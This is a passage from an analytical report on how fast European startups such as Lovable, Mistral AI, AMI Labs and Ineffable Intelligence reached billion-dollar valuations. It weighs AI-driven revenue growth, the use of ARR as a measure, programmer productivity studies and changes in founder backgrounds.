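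Lovable has the highest ratio of valuation to annual recurring revenue (ARR) of the four, partly because its revenue figure is two months older than its valuation, while the figures for Bolt and Cursor date from after their valuations were set. In March, Lovable was adding almost $2.5 million of ARR a week. At that rate, it would have had about $70 million by the July round, giving a ratio of about 26. Windsurf's $3 billion was the price in an agreed sale to OpenAI that later collapsed, so it is weaker evidence than a completed funding round.

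Comparisons like this can show that a price is in line with the market, but not whether the whole market is overpriced. All four prices date from the same seven months, so if investors were too optimistic about AI coding tools, they would have overpaid in all four cases. Still, Lovable had tens of thousands of paying customers before it became a unicorn, which supports PitchBook's first explanation, that more companies can now meet the standard for a $1 billion valuation.

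How long Lovable took depends on the starting date:

- GPT Engineer's release in June 2023, a date given by Sacra, makes it 25 months.
- The company's founding in November 2023 makes it 20 months.
- The relaunch in November 2024 makes it eight months.

The eight-month figure is the best known. Fortune (2026) repeats it from a report by Antler, an investor in Lovable. But Accel counts "within two years of founding", so the relevant figure is 20 months, which is four months under the limit. Lovable would narrowly miss the limit if a database used the release of GPT Engineer as the founding date. Removing Lovable from the fast group would lower Accel's share from 20% to 19%.

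### Research labs: the founders' records

Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, reached $1 billion even sooner. Its three founders had been researchers at Google and Meta, and in June 2023 they raised €105 million in what was then Europe's largest seed round. The Irish Times' *Four-week-old AI start-up raises record €105m in European push* (2023) reported that the company had no product yet and that its first employees had started work days before. Silicon Republic reported that its website was a single page. The lead investor, Lightspeed, named the founders' skills as one of its reasons for investing. Its announcement, *Building With Mistral* (2023), described them as key members of Meta's and Alphabet's AI research teams.

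Mistral's valuation in its seed round was €240 million (about $260 million), including the new money. If the investors received ordinary new shares for all of their €105 million, they got 44% of the company, an unusually large stake for a first round. The valuation was above the $207 million starting point calculated earlier, but that calculation assumed a first round on the founding day, and Mistral raised its first round at least a few weeks later. With two yearly step-ups of 2.2, it would have passed $1 billion in June 2025, just over two years after its founding.

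Mistral got there within six months instead. On 11 December 2023, it announced a second round of €385 million. It did not disclose its valuation, and Mukherjee (2023) relied on an unnamed source for a figure of €2 billion. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023) confirms the figure and specifies that it is post-money, so the new investors got about 19% of the company. The law firm advised the lead investor, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

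Mistral's step-up depends heavily on the definition used. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source generative AI startup Mistral AI raises $415M in funding* (2023) reports that the company's value had risen more than sevenfold. The increase is 8.3 times between the two post-money valuations, and 6.7 times from the first post-money valuation to the second pre-money one. Either is at least three times PitchBook's usual 2.2. By the second round, Mistral had released models that other people could use, so the new investors had more evidence on which to judge the company than the first group had.

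Sources differ on when Mistral started. École Polytechnique (2023), where two of the founders studied, gives February 2023, Fortune (2025) gives April, and the Irish Times article implies mid-May. Mistral meets the two-year test on any of these dates, since it passed $1 billion within ten months of the earliest.

Two labs that raised money in 2026 went straight to a valuation of $1 billion or more. The first was Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, the Paris company of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. On 10 March it announced a seed round of $1.03 billion. The company was not yet three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It had no product or revenue and, as Hawley (2026) notes in *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03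 Billion*, did not expect either soon. Its central bet, according to Oreskovic (2026), is that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are the wrong tool for building truly intelligent machines.

Seven weeks later, Ineffable Intelligence in London announced a slightly larger seed round of $1.1 billion. Its founder, David Silver, had led the team at Google DeepMind that built AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that mastered the game of Go. According to The Deep Dive (2026), the company was founded in November 2025 and had no product, revenue or public roadmap. The American venture firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026).

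Ineffable's $5.1 billion valuation is post-money, meaning it includes the new cash, while AMI's $3.5 billion valuation is pre-money. Adding the new cash brings AMI to about $4.5 billion, around $600 million less than Ineffable. The investors got 23% of AMI and 22% of Ineffable, close to the one-fifth in the earlier example of a lab that needs $1 billion.

Both companies were certain to become unicorns once investors agreed to buy more than $1 billion of new shares. A post-money valuation includes the money raised, so a company that raises $1.1 billion is valued above $1 billion even if investors assign no value to its founders, staff and ideas. Investors still had to be willing to put in that much, and they valued the two companies at $3.5 billion and $4 billion before the new money. But for a lab with a billion-dollar computing budget, reaching a $1 billion valuation is no longer a sign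 that the business has grown.

Some buyers may also have had reasons to invest besides the expected return. Nvidia, which invested in both, sells the chips that AI labs use, so it can gain from a lab's spending even if the lab's shares do badly. Quartz (2026) cites a report that Nvidia's venture arm put at least $250 million into Ineffable, nearly a quarter of the round. The British government also invested in the Ineffable round, through its Sovereign AI fund and $20 million from the British Business Bank. Muvija M reports that the government aimed to strengthen the country's AI capabilities. The bank's investment bought only about 0.4% of the company, so it can't have had much influence on the price, but Nvidia's was large enough that it could have.

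These labs are the best evidence for PitchBook's second explanation, that the threshold is easier to reach. There have always been a few scientists as exceptional as Silver and LeCun, but investors will now pay more than $1 billion before such people have built anything at their new companies. American startups had set a precedent. Oreskovic mentions Thinking Machines Lab, which raised a $2 billion seed round in June 2025.

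### Defence, data centres and drugs

Harmattan AI, a French company that develops software and autonomous systems for military use, raised $200 million in January 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 billion, which implies that the investors got about 14% of the company. The Next Web's *Europe's not-so-dry January* (2026) lists it among five European companies that became unicorns that month. A large defence contract can support a high valuation before a company has delivered much, because governments pay reliably and place orders years ahead. The Next Web mentions early interest in Harmattan from industry partners, which is much less firm than a signed order.

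Harmattan plausibly belongs in Accel's fast group, but this can't be confirmed because The Next Web doesn't say whether it was founded in January 2024 or later, as it must have been to qualify. Much of the money going into European defence has raised the valuations of older companies, such as the drone makers Quantum Systems and Tekever, which were both well over two years old when they joined the list in May 2025.

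Some businesses, such as AI labs, need large sums before they can sell anything. Nscale, which builds data centres for AI, raised $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Granda and colleagues rank this as the fifth-largest round by any unicorn worldwide in that quarter, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo. The size of the round puts Nscale's valuation above $1 billion. Nscale may well have reached that valuation within two years, but confirming this would require the dates it was founded and first valued at $1 billion, and PitchBook's tracker includes neither.

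Verdiva Bio, a London drug developer, is a stronger candidate. Heim (2025), in *More than 10 European startups became unicorns this year*, reports that it raised $410 million in January 2025, less than a year after its launch. This was its first announced round, and the money was for a range of drugs that includes a pill similar to Ozempic and Wegovy. Heim calls it an instant unicorn but gives no valuation. Verdiva was worth at least $1 billion if the investors got 41% of the company or less for their $410 million. Investors usually get less than that, though Mistral's seed investors appear to have got 44%. Verdiva probably belongs in the fast group, unless its founders registered the company long before they launched it.

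### Which companies pass the two-year test

The table was reconstructed from press reports and announcements and is not Accel's own list. It includes only companies whose founding date and valuation are clear enough to confirm that they reached $1 billion within two years.

| Company | Founded | First round | Round that passed $1 billion | Lead or main investors in that round | Time from founding |
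|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | November 2023 | $7.5 million, October 2024 | $200 million at $1.8 billion, July 2025 | Accel | 20 months |
| Mistral AI | February to May 2023 | €105 million at €240 million, June 2023 | €385 million at €2 billion, December 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz | 7 to 10 months |
| AMI Labs | About December 2025 | The same round | $1.03 billion at $4.5 billion, March 2026 | Cathay Innovation, Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia and others | Under 3 months |
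| Ineffable Intelligence | November 2025 | The same round | $1.1 billion at $5.1 billion, April 2026 | Sequoia and Lightspeed | 5 months |

Even if Verdiva, Harmattan and Nscale all qualify, this section covers at most seven of the roughly 17 companies in Accel's fast group. The two labs from 2026 may not be in the group if Accel and Dealroom stopped collecting data before the spring. Ominimo can't be in it, because its round came a month after the report. The companies here are also among the most heavily reported, so they may be more extreme than the rest.

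American firms led the deciding round at three of the four companies in the table, although Accel also invests from London. Tech.eu reports Antler's finding that two thirds of the venture firms behind Europe's rocketships are European. Both can be true because European firms often invest earlier, as Creandum and byFounders did in Lovable, and American firms join as rounds get larger.

Heim's list of 12 companies that became European unicorns between January and July 2025 provides a rough check on Accel's 20% share. Lovable reached $1 billion within two years and Verdiva probably did, while the other ten took longer. Fuse Energy, founded in 2022, took at least two and a half years, and the film-streaming service Mubi took 18. Two out of 12 is 17%, close to Accel's figure, but one company more or fewer would change the result by eight percentage points.

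None of the four confirmed companies followed the usual path of doubling in value about once a year. Mistral and Lovable made a much bigger jump in a single round, and the other two started above $1 billion. Dealroom found that six of the 38 companies that reached $10 billion fastest were also worth more than $1 billion at their first recorded round. A database can miss a small early round, so a few of the six may have had an earlier one at a lower valuation.

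A company valued above $1 billion in its first round becomes a unicorn as soon as that round closes. If Accel's fast group includes three such companies, AMI, Ineffable and Verdiva, removing them would leave 14 fast unicorns out of 83, or 17%, still more than three times the earlier 5%. Removing all such companies would bring the share back to 5% only if they made up 13 or 14 of the 17 fast unicorns. They made up about one in six of Dealroom's group, which would be roughly three of Accel's 17.

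## Whether AI makes the companies themselves grow faster

Startups may be reaching $1 billion faster because their businesses are growing faster or because money is easier to raise. Accel's partners give the first explanation. Matt Robinson told Nolan that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost any sector. Buyers see its value sooner, so they decide faster and sign larger contracts, which lets startups raise their next round sooner. Founders also hurry because the first company to address a market seriously tends to keep it.

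Robinson and Zhenya Loginov also say that the best teams use AI heavily themselves. These teams run several coding agents (AI programs that write and test software with little supervision) at once and automate much of their sales work, so they can stay small. Lovable's Anton Osika instead emphasises that AI lets people who can't program build software.

### Sectors and buyers

The claim about sectors is fairly well supported. Menlo Ventures (2025) counted at least 10 AI products with more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue (ARR) and 50 with more than $100 million. The biggest provide access to AI models, but the rest are used for many kinds of work. Menlo also has a financial interest in AI companies' success, since it is an investor in Anthropic and Lovable.

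But AI can't be the whole reason for Europe's fast unicorns, because about eight of the 21 European rocketships in Klink's count were not AI companies. These include the drug developer Verdiva Bio, the energy company Fuse and the phone maker Nothing.

There is much less evidence that sales cycles have collapsed. The payments company Stripe reports that 20% of the startups registered through its Atlas service in 2025 charged a customer within 30 days, up from 8% in 2020. That measures how soon a startup begins selling, and a buyer might still take months to decide. In a somewhat more relevant survey of 342 business software companies, summarised by the software vendor Ambassador, the median time to earn back the cost of winning a customer fell modestly, from 18 months to 16.

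Lovable largely avoids the sales cycle because people can try it for free before paying from $25 a month. Constantin (2026) says in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'* that two thirds of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue) use Lovable, often because employees found it themselves. An employee can decide to use it in an afternoon, but that commits the employer to very little. In *The AI churn wave*, Poyar describes AI contracts that let customers leave after three months, and says 70–80% of those customers do. Some buyers may be deciding faster because the decision is easy to reverse.

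### Revenue compared with earlier software companies

In 2024, Stripe made one of the fairer comparisons, between the 100 highest-grossing private AI companies among its customers and 100 promising subscription software companies from 2018. Indie Hackers, a website for founders, reports that the AI companies took a median of 11 months to reach $1 million in annual revenue, compared with 15 months for the older group. The AI companies reached $30 million after about 20 months. The venture firm Wing reports that they grew from $1 million to $30 million about five times as fast as the older companies, so most of their advantage came after the first million.

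*State of AI* (Dholakia, Droesch and colleagues, 2025), from the venture firm Bessemer, gives newer and more dramatic figures. It divides successful AI startups into "supernovas" and "shooting stars" and compares them with the top private cloud companies, which sell software subscriptions over the internet.

| Average ARR | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Time to $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
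| AI supernovas | $40 million | $125 million | – | – | 1.5 years |
| AI shooting stars | $3 million | $12 million | $40 million | $103 million | 4 years |
| Top cloud companies | – | – | – | – | Just under 7 years |

Bessemer chose both AI groups from companies that had done well, so neither average describes an ordinary AI startup. The venture firm a16z has a broader sample of companies it considered seriously. The median business-software startup in that sample reached a little over $2 million of ARR in its first year, and the median consumer startup reached $4.2 million. Both are good results, but a tenth or less of a supernova's first-year ARR.

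Stripe's annual figures are less selective because they cover all new businesses that joined its platform. The 2025 group grew about 50% faster than the 2024 group, and twice as many companies reached $10 million in ARR within three months of launch. Stripe doesn't separate AI companies from the rest in these figures, so causes other than AI could have contributed.

Stripe's *Inside the AI economy* (2026) suggests that AI companies also grow faster because they sell abroad almost immediately, a cause Accel's partners don't mention in Fortune. In 2025 they had customers in 42 countries in their first year, compared with 25 for the fastest-growing subscription software companies a few years earlier. Selling abroad early matters a lot for a startup in Stockholm or Paris, whose home market is small.

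Some comparisons exaggerate the difference. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, surveyed more than 3,400 startup founders and senior leaders and reports average revenue growth of 156% a year at "AI-native" startups, against 65% for startups overall (AWS, 2026). But AWS counts a startup as AI-native only if it is under five years old. Young companies tend to grow faster in percentage terms because they start with less revenue, so part of the gap would probably exist without AI.

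Together, these sources make it likely that the best AI companies grow faster than the best software companies did before them. It is less clear how far this extends to the typical AI startup.

### Lovable's revenue

Lovable's ARR can be followed from its relaunch in November 2024. Tech.eu's *Lovable becomes fastest software company ever to reach $100M ARR* (2025) reports the $100 million milestone, Nolan's *Lovable's CEO targets enterprise customers* (2025) reports the $200 million milestone, and TechCrunch's *Lovable says it has hit $500M in annualized revenue* (2026) reports the next two. Nearly all the figures come from the company's own announcements.

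| Date | ARR | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $7 million (estimate) | Stanoev |
| February 2025 | $17 million (estimate) | Stanoev |
| July 2025 | $100 million | Tech.eu |
| November 2025 | $200 million | Nolan |
| End of 2025 | $250 million (estimate) | Stanoev |
| February 2026 | $400 million | TechCrunch |
| June 2026 | $500 million | TechCrunch |
| September 2026 | $600 million | Constantin |

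Lovable's ARR doubled in the four months to November 2025 and doubled again in the next three. Growth then slowed to 20% between May and September 2026, by Stanoev's dates, or about 73% a year. That would be excellent for most companies, but Lovable had forecast that it could reach $1 billion in ARR within 12 months. TechCrunch dates the forecast to August 2024, presumably a mistake for 2025, since Lovable had hardly any revenue in 2024. In September 2026, ARR was at 60% of the $1 billion target.

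The July 2025 figure also lowers the revenue multiple for Lovable's first billion-dollar valuation. The valuation was 26 to 36 times ARR based on older revenue figures, but 18 times the $100 million of ARR that Lovable announced about a week after the round, the same multiple as for Bolt and Cursor. Fortune (2025) reports that Lovable was next valued at $6.6 billion in December, 33 times the $200 million of ARR it had announced a month earlier.

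The August 2026 valuation of $13.3 billion was 22 to 27 times ARR, depending on whether ARR is taken from June or September. Between July 2025 and August 2026, the valuation grew 7.4-fold and ARR grew five- to sixfold. Most of the increase therefore came from sales growth, as Accel's explanation predicts.

### How ARR can mislead

Scaling up current income to a full year assumes that customers stay. Poyar and the subscription analytics company ChartMogul tested that assumption for about 3,500 software companies, including 200 AI-native ones. They measured gross revenue retention, the share of subscription revenue that remains after a year, ignoring upgrades. The median for AI-native companies was 40%.

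Suppose a company has $100 million of ARR and 40% retention. If customers leave at a steady rate, the average revenue over the year, as a share of the starting level, is

(1 − 0.4) ÷ −ln(0.4) ≈ 0.65

so its existing customers will pay about $65 million over the next 12 months. To keep ARR at $100 million, the company has to replace $60 million of it with new sales.

Price makes a big difference to how much revenue AI products retain. Those that cost less than $50 a month kept only 23%, while those above $250 kept 70%, about the same as ordinary business software. Retention also rose from 27% in January 2025 to 40% that September, perhaps because many people who were only curious had already left.

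Other sources find a smaller retention problem, or none. High Alpha's *Does It Pay to Be AI-Native?* reports identical median retention for AI-native companies and software companies that added AI to existing products. High Alpha's companies may sell more to businesses and less to consumers, which would fit Poyar's findings on price. *AI Apps Convert Great But Churn 30% Faster* (Ferraz, 2026) cites data on more than 115,000 subscription apps. AI apps lost paying subscribers 30% faster but earned nearly 40% more per user over the whole time users stayed.

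Lovable's main plan starts at $25 a month, in the price range with the worst retention. But in November 2025 the company reported net retention above 100%, meaning that extra spending by existing customers more than made up for the revenue lost from those who left. That is far better than Poyar's median of 32% for cheap AI products, but it isn't strong evidence of loyalty yet, because the product had been on sale for only a year and most customers had joined much more recently.

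A second problem is that much of the income doesn't come from subscriptions. Lovable's customers buy extra credits when they build more, and Stripe says two thirds of the companies on Forbes magazine's list of 50 leading AI startups charge partly by usage. If a company earns $5 million from subscriptions and $3 million from extra credits in a busy month, multiplying that month's total by 12 gives $96 million, of which only $60 million is recurring in the usual sense. TechCrunch describes Lovable's $500 million as an "annualized revenue run rate", while Nolan calls it ARR, so the two terms are hard to distinguish in practice.

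AI companies also pay for the models they use. When someone builds an app with Lovable, Lovable pays a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic for the computing. Lovable's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service) was 36% in May 2025, according to Stanoev, with a target of 65% for the second half of 2026. Dholakia and colleagues say supernovas' gross margins average about 25% and are often negative. High Alpha's median for software companies that have added AI is 80%.

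These effects multiply. With a 25% margin and 40% retention, $100 million of ARR produces about $16 million of gross profit from existing customers over the next year. With an 80% margin and 84% retention, the median in the survey that Ambassador summarises, the same ARR produces about $73 million. This is only an illustration because the figures come from different samples, but it suggests that a dollar of ARR can be worth much less at a supernova than at an ordinary software company.

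### Rounds closer together

In a16z's sample, startups raised a Series A eight or nine months after they first earned revenue. Lovable raised its later rounds just as quickly, with its Series B five months after its Series A and its Series C eight months after that. Fast sales would explain this pace, but so would competition among investors. PitchBook's European report shows that investors favour AI, which accounts for nearly a quarter of the region's venture-backed startups but more than half of its deals in 2026.

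### Do teams stay small?

Dholakia and colleagues report average ARR per employee of $1.13 million at supernovas and $164,000 at shooting stars, the AI companies that reach $100 million in four years. The median in the survey of ordinary software companies that Ambassador summarises is $175,000. Of the two AI groups, then, only supernovas have higher ARR per employee than ordinary software companies.

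The supernovas' lead per employee also shrinks, from more than six times to about two, once the cost of AI models is included. At a 25% gross margin, their $1.13 million of ARR per employee leaves about $283,000 of gross profit. At an 80% margin, the comparison group's $175,000 leaves $140,000. The supernovas have replaced some of their payroll with payments to model suppliers.

Valhalla AI Launchpad Nordic's *Key facts about Lovable* says that the company has 146 employees or close to a thousand, depending on the source. With $400 million of ARR, that is $2.7 million or about $400,000 per employee. The higher figure would be exceptionally high even for a supernova, while the lower would be well below Bessemer's average for that group.

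In the same newsletter as Accel's findings, Nolan describes a Ramp Economics Lab study of more than 21,000 American companies. Companies that spent heavily on AI grew their headcount by 10% in the two years after adopting it, while light users saw no significant change. If AI made small teams sufficient, heavy users might be expected to hire less. But as Nolan notes, fast-growing startups may be more likely to buy AI, and they might have hired even more people without it.

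Antler's Fridtjof Berge told Fortune that founders can perhaps now do with $100,000 what once took a few million. If so, cheaper product development alone should lead to smaller funding rounds, but the most successful founders raise more than their predecessors did. Lovable, for example, has raised about $950 million in total. Companies can have reasons to raise money they don't strictly need, such as outspending rivals.

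### How much more do programmers produce?

Robinson says the best teams now do in days what used to take months of engineering. Two large studies from 2026 measured AI's effect on programmers, and both found big gains, though far smaller than the one Robinson describes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before merging it into the product. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so conditions were unusually favourable.

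The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers gained about 12% when they first adopted the tools, and the rest came as they used them more.

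The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. These methods may be too strict, because they attribute the company's steep rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI, even though AI use was rising at the same time.

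Startups might gain more than this company, whose code dates back to 2012. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones, and a company under two years old has only new code. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so their age may not fully explain the larger gain.

The increase wasn't just padding, because the typical pull request got larger and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

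In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages between writing code and getting it to customers. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. The table shows output after adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

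| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but made only 30% more releases, which are versions packaged for people to use. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the work people still have to do between writing code and releasing it, such as checking changes and deciding what to launch. In their model, AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25.

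A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what that number means. If X is the amount of code, H is human effort, and both start at 1, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because human effort then limits output. Further gains have to come from giving AI more of the work in the later stages, which newer tools have begun to handle.

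The researchers also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four. The finding doesn't cover business software, where much of the money is. It does qualify Osika's explanation, since more people can now build software without a matching rise in use. Lovable can earn money from the builders even if nobody uses what they build. The Next Web reports that eight in ten Lovable users who answered a survey intended to make money from their projects, and that some had earned five- or six-figure sums, though the company didn't disclose how many.

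Neither study compares startups that use AI with similar ones that don't. The best test would give AI tools and training to a random half of a group of startups and track the revenue of both halves. AWS and Ramp compare existing companies, so they can't rule out that stronger startups adopt AI sooner. A 30% or even 100% increase in engineering output would be a real help to a young company, but it would not by itself cut the time to reach $1 billion from seven years to two.

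### Does the first company keep its market?

Robinson's claim about first movers doesn't fit coding tools well. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first widely adopted AI coding assistant. Cursor arrived in 2023 and, according to Stripe, doubled its run rate from $1 billion to $2 billion in three months. The company that He and colleagues studied dropped Cursor in February 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Code became dominant there within months. Cursor could keep growing without that customer because the whole market was expanding so fast.

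The largest AI companies have changed places too. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Anthropic had any revenue. Being early helped OpenAI become enormous, but by May 2026 Anthropic had the higher valuation. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

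The Swedish legal software company Legora is a European example. Its American competitor Harvey announced $100 million in ARR in August 2025 (Tunguz, 2026, *How does the market value an AI harness?*), and Legora passed the same mark within nine months. According to Tunguz (2026), in *AI Harness' ARR Multiples*, investors valued Harvey at 50 times ARR and Legora at 56 times.

Tunguz's data also give Robinson some support. Sierra, which makes AI customer service agents, was valued at 100 times ARR, and Tunguz finds that a company's position in its category explains differences in this multiple better than its growth rate does. Investors evidently pay extra for apparent leaders. Those leaders may not keep their positions, however, since retention of 40% suggests that many customers find it easy to leave.

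Another difficulty for Lovable is that it depends on suppliers that compete with it. Stanoev lists OpenAI and Anthropic as its model providers, and their assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, can both build simple apps. Someone who already pays for one of those assistants may not need Lovable for a small project.

### Growth or easier access to capital

The revenue a company needs for a $1 billion valuation depends on the multiple investors will pay. At 18 times annual recurring revenue, the multiple in Lovable's July 2025 round, a company needs $56 million. At 50 times it needs $20 million, and at 100 times it needs $10 million.

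An average supernova has $40 million of ARR after one year and becomes a unicorn at 25 times ARR. An average shooting star has $12 million after two years and needs a multiple of 83. The supernova can reach $1 billion mainly through sales, while the shooting star also needs investors willing to pay a very high multiple. Tunguz writes that investors are again paying 100 times ARR, as they did in 2021, though the companies are now growing about three times as fast, which justifies at least part of the price.

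Growth and capital are also hard to separate because a company can use capital to grow faster. A company with a negative gross margin sells its product for less than it costs to provide, and investors cover the difference. Low prices attract customers and raise ARR, which supports the next valuation. Some of the fast growth in Bessemer's figures may therefore result from easy access to capital.

Antler (2026) divides Europe's "rocketships" into "jets", such as Lovable and Legora, which grow revenue quickly with little capital, and "juggernauts", such as AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, which need a lot of it. Of the four companies confirmed to have passed $1 billion within two years, only Lovable clearly had rapid sales. Mistral passed that mark only months after releasing its first models, and AMI and Ineffable passed it with nothing to sell.

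Shorter sales cycles can't have sped up the growth of companies that had no customers. AI still matters to the juggernauts' valuations, because investors are betting on what the technology will earn later.

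## Who founds these companies

The founders of AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence had worked in research at Meta and Google, and backgrounds like theirs have become more common among founders of European unicorns. Nolan reports the change for founders with experience at Big Tech companies (such as Alphabet and Microsoft), experience in academia, or doctorates, and Aksu adds figures for those with MBAs.

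| Founder background | Unicorns minted before 2023 | Unicorns minted since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Tech | 11% | 23% |
| Academia | 12% | 23% |
| Doctorate | 9% | 18% |
| MBA | 16% | 8% |

Microsoft and Alphabet have also overtaken the consulting firms BCG and McKinsey as the most common sources of founders.

These percentages describe all companies that have become unicorns since 2023, four fifths of which took longer than two years to do so. A rise of 12 percentage points among 86 companies is about ten companies, so anywhere from none to all of the additional Big Tech founders could be at the 17 fast unicorns.

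It isn't clear whether the PhD percentages count founders or companies. Nolan writes that 18% of founders have a PhD, while Aksu writes that 18% of companies have a founder with one. If 10% of founders have a PhD and co-founders' degrees are unrelated, 27% of companies with three founders will have at least one founder with a PhD. Nolan's reading fits better, because Aksu says that 10–15% of founders in earlier years had a PhD, which is hard to reconcile with only 9% of companies having such a founder.

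The samples are small too. If Revelio's 290 companies divide between the two periods in the same proportion as Accel's 402, about 62 are recent, and 18% of those is 11. If the percentages are shares of companies, a change as large as the one reported would occur by chance about one time in 60 for Big Tech experience, one in 20 for doctorates and one in eight for MBAs. The evidence for a shift towards Big Tech is therefore stronger than the evidence for a decline in MBAs.

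### Revelio's figures by founding year

Revelio matched each founder to a career profile, so its results depend on how complete those profiles are. A founder whose profile omits an early job will look less experienced than they are.

Aksu's article on this data gives much more striking figures than Accel's report. Almost a third of founders in the 2024–2025 group have a PhD, and none has an MBA. The share with experience in finance or consulting fell from about half around 2021–2022 to a quarter, while Big Tech and academia rose to roughly 30–35%.

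The figures differ mainly because most of Aksu's group companies by the year they were founded, while Accel's group them by the year they reached $1 billion. When Aksu published in July 2026, a company founded in 2024 or 2025 had had at most two and a half years to reach $1 billion. The newest group must therefore consist almost entirely of fast unicorns, so it gives the best available picture of their founders. But it can contain only a handful of companies. If there are ten, with two founders each, "almost a third" means six people. Even if 8% of such founders normally had an MBA, a group of 20 would include none nearly one time in five.

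Founders' average work experience dipped in 2023, which Aksu attributes mostly to one company, SheMed, a women's health business whose very young founders reached a $1 billion valuation within a year. A few founders can shift the average of a small group. If ten founders had 13 years of experience each, replacing two of them with people who had worked for one year would lower the average to 10.6 years.

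Antler's figures on technical founders have changed similarly as the group has grown. Antler's *The Era of Execution* (2025) put the share at 90% for European unicorns founded since 2022, compared with 26% before 2020. By September 2026, when the number of rocketships had risen from 14 to 33, Tech.eu reported 77%. That is still nearly three times the pre-2020 share, but well below the 100% that Klink gave in January for rocketships founded in the previous two years.

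### Are founders getting older or younger?

Aksu finds that founders have more work experience than they used to when they start their companies. The average rose from about nine years for companies founded in the mid-2010s to more than 14 for those founded in 2020–2022, then fell to about 13 for the most recent group. Klink seems to find the opposite at Europe's AI rocketships, where the average age of founders has fallen from 32 to 28. Klink attributes this to AI making experience less necessary.

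Revelio's analysis covers founders of unicorns in every sector, while Klink's figure covers only founders of AI companies started since 2020, of which there were about 13 at the end of 2025. Antler's worldwide data shows both trends. Lichtenberg reports that the average age of AI unicorn founders fell from 40 in 2020 to 29 in 2024, while the average for all unicorn founders rose to 33. Low (2026), reposting CNBC's coverage of the same study, dates the peak of 40 to 2021 and gives slightly different averages for all founders.

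| Founders | Average age | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| All unicorns worldwide, 2014 | 30 | Low |
| All unicorns worldwide, minted 2022–2024 | 34 | Low |
| AI unicorns worldwide, 2024 | 29 | Lichtenberg |
| European AI rocketships, end of 2025 | 28 | Klink |
| European jets, 2026 | 31 | Tech.eu |
| European juggernauts, 2026 | 37 | Tech.eu |

The last two rows show that founders' backgrounds differ between juggernauts, the rocketships that need a lot of capital, and jets, which grow on sales. Among juggernaut founders, 38.5% have PhDs, compared with 10% of jet founders. Around 35% of juggernaut founders have worked in Big Tech or research labs, while no jet founders have. Jet founders are more likely to have held leadership roles, at 81% compared with 51%.

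The measures also differ, since Revelio counts years of work and Antler counts age. Someone who starts working at 23 and founds a company after 13 years of work is 36, about the age of Antler's juggernaut founders. If the same person founded it after nine years, they would be 32, close to the average for jets. The conversion is rough because people with doctorates often start their careers later, unless their profiles list their research as a job.

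Klink's average of 28 could also change quickly. If the 13 AI rocketships had 33 founders in total, adding Yann LeCun, who was 65 when AMI Labs began, would raise it by more than a year. It is unclear what the average fell from. Klink uses 32 as the earlier average for AI rocketships, but Tech.eu's *Europe's AI-native founders are building faster — and younger — than ever* (2026) gives 32 as Antler's average for all European unicorns. *The Era of Execution* puts that broader average at 39 and the average for all rocketship founders at 34.

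Young founders were not the norm before AI either. Fortune's *What does it really take to be a unicorn founder* (2021) describes research by the investor Ali Tamaseb on more than 200 American unicorns founded between 2005 and 2018. The median chief executive was 34 at founding, and more founders had PhDs than had dropped out of university. In German-speaking countries, founders had worked for seven years on average, but 24% had worked for less than one, according to Antler's *How to build a unicorn in the DACH region*.

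Even in AI, most founders probably aren't fresh out of university. In 2024 Accel and Dealroom studied 221 generative AI startups in Europe and Israel, most of them far from being unicorns. Dealroom's *欧洲和以色列的创始人工厂*, a Chinese posting of that study, reports that their founders had an average of ten years of prior work experience. The most likely reading of the evidence is that Europe's typical unicorn founder has become more experienced, while a small number of AI software companies have founders in their late twenties or early thirties.

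### Startups founded by former unicorn employees

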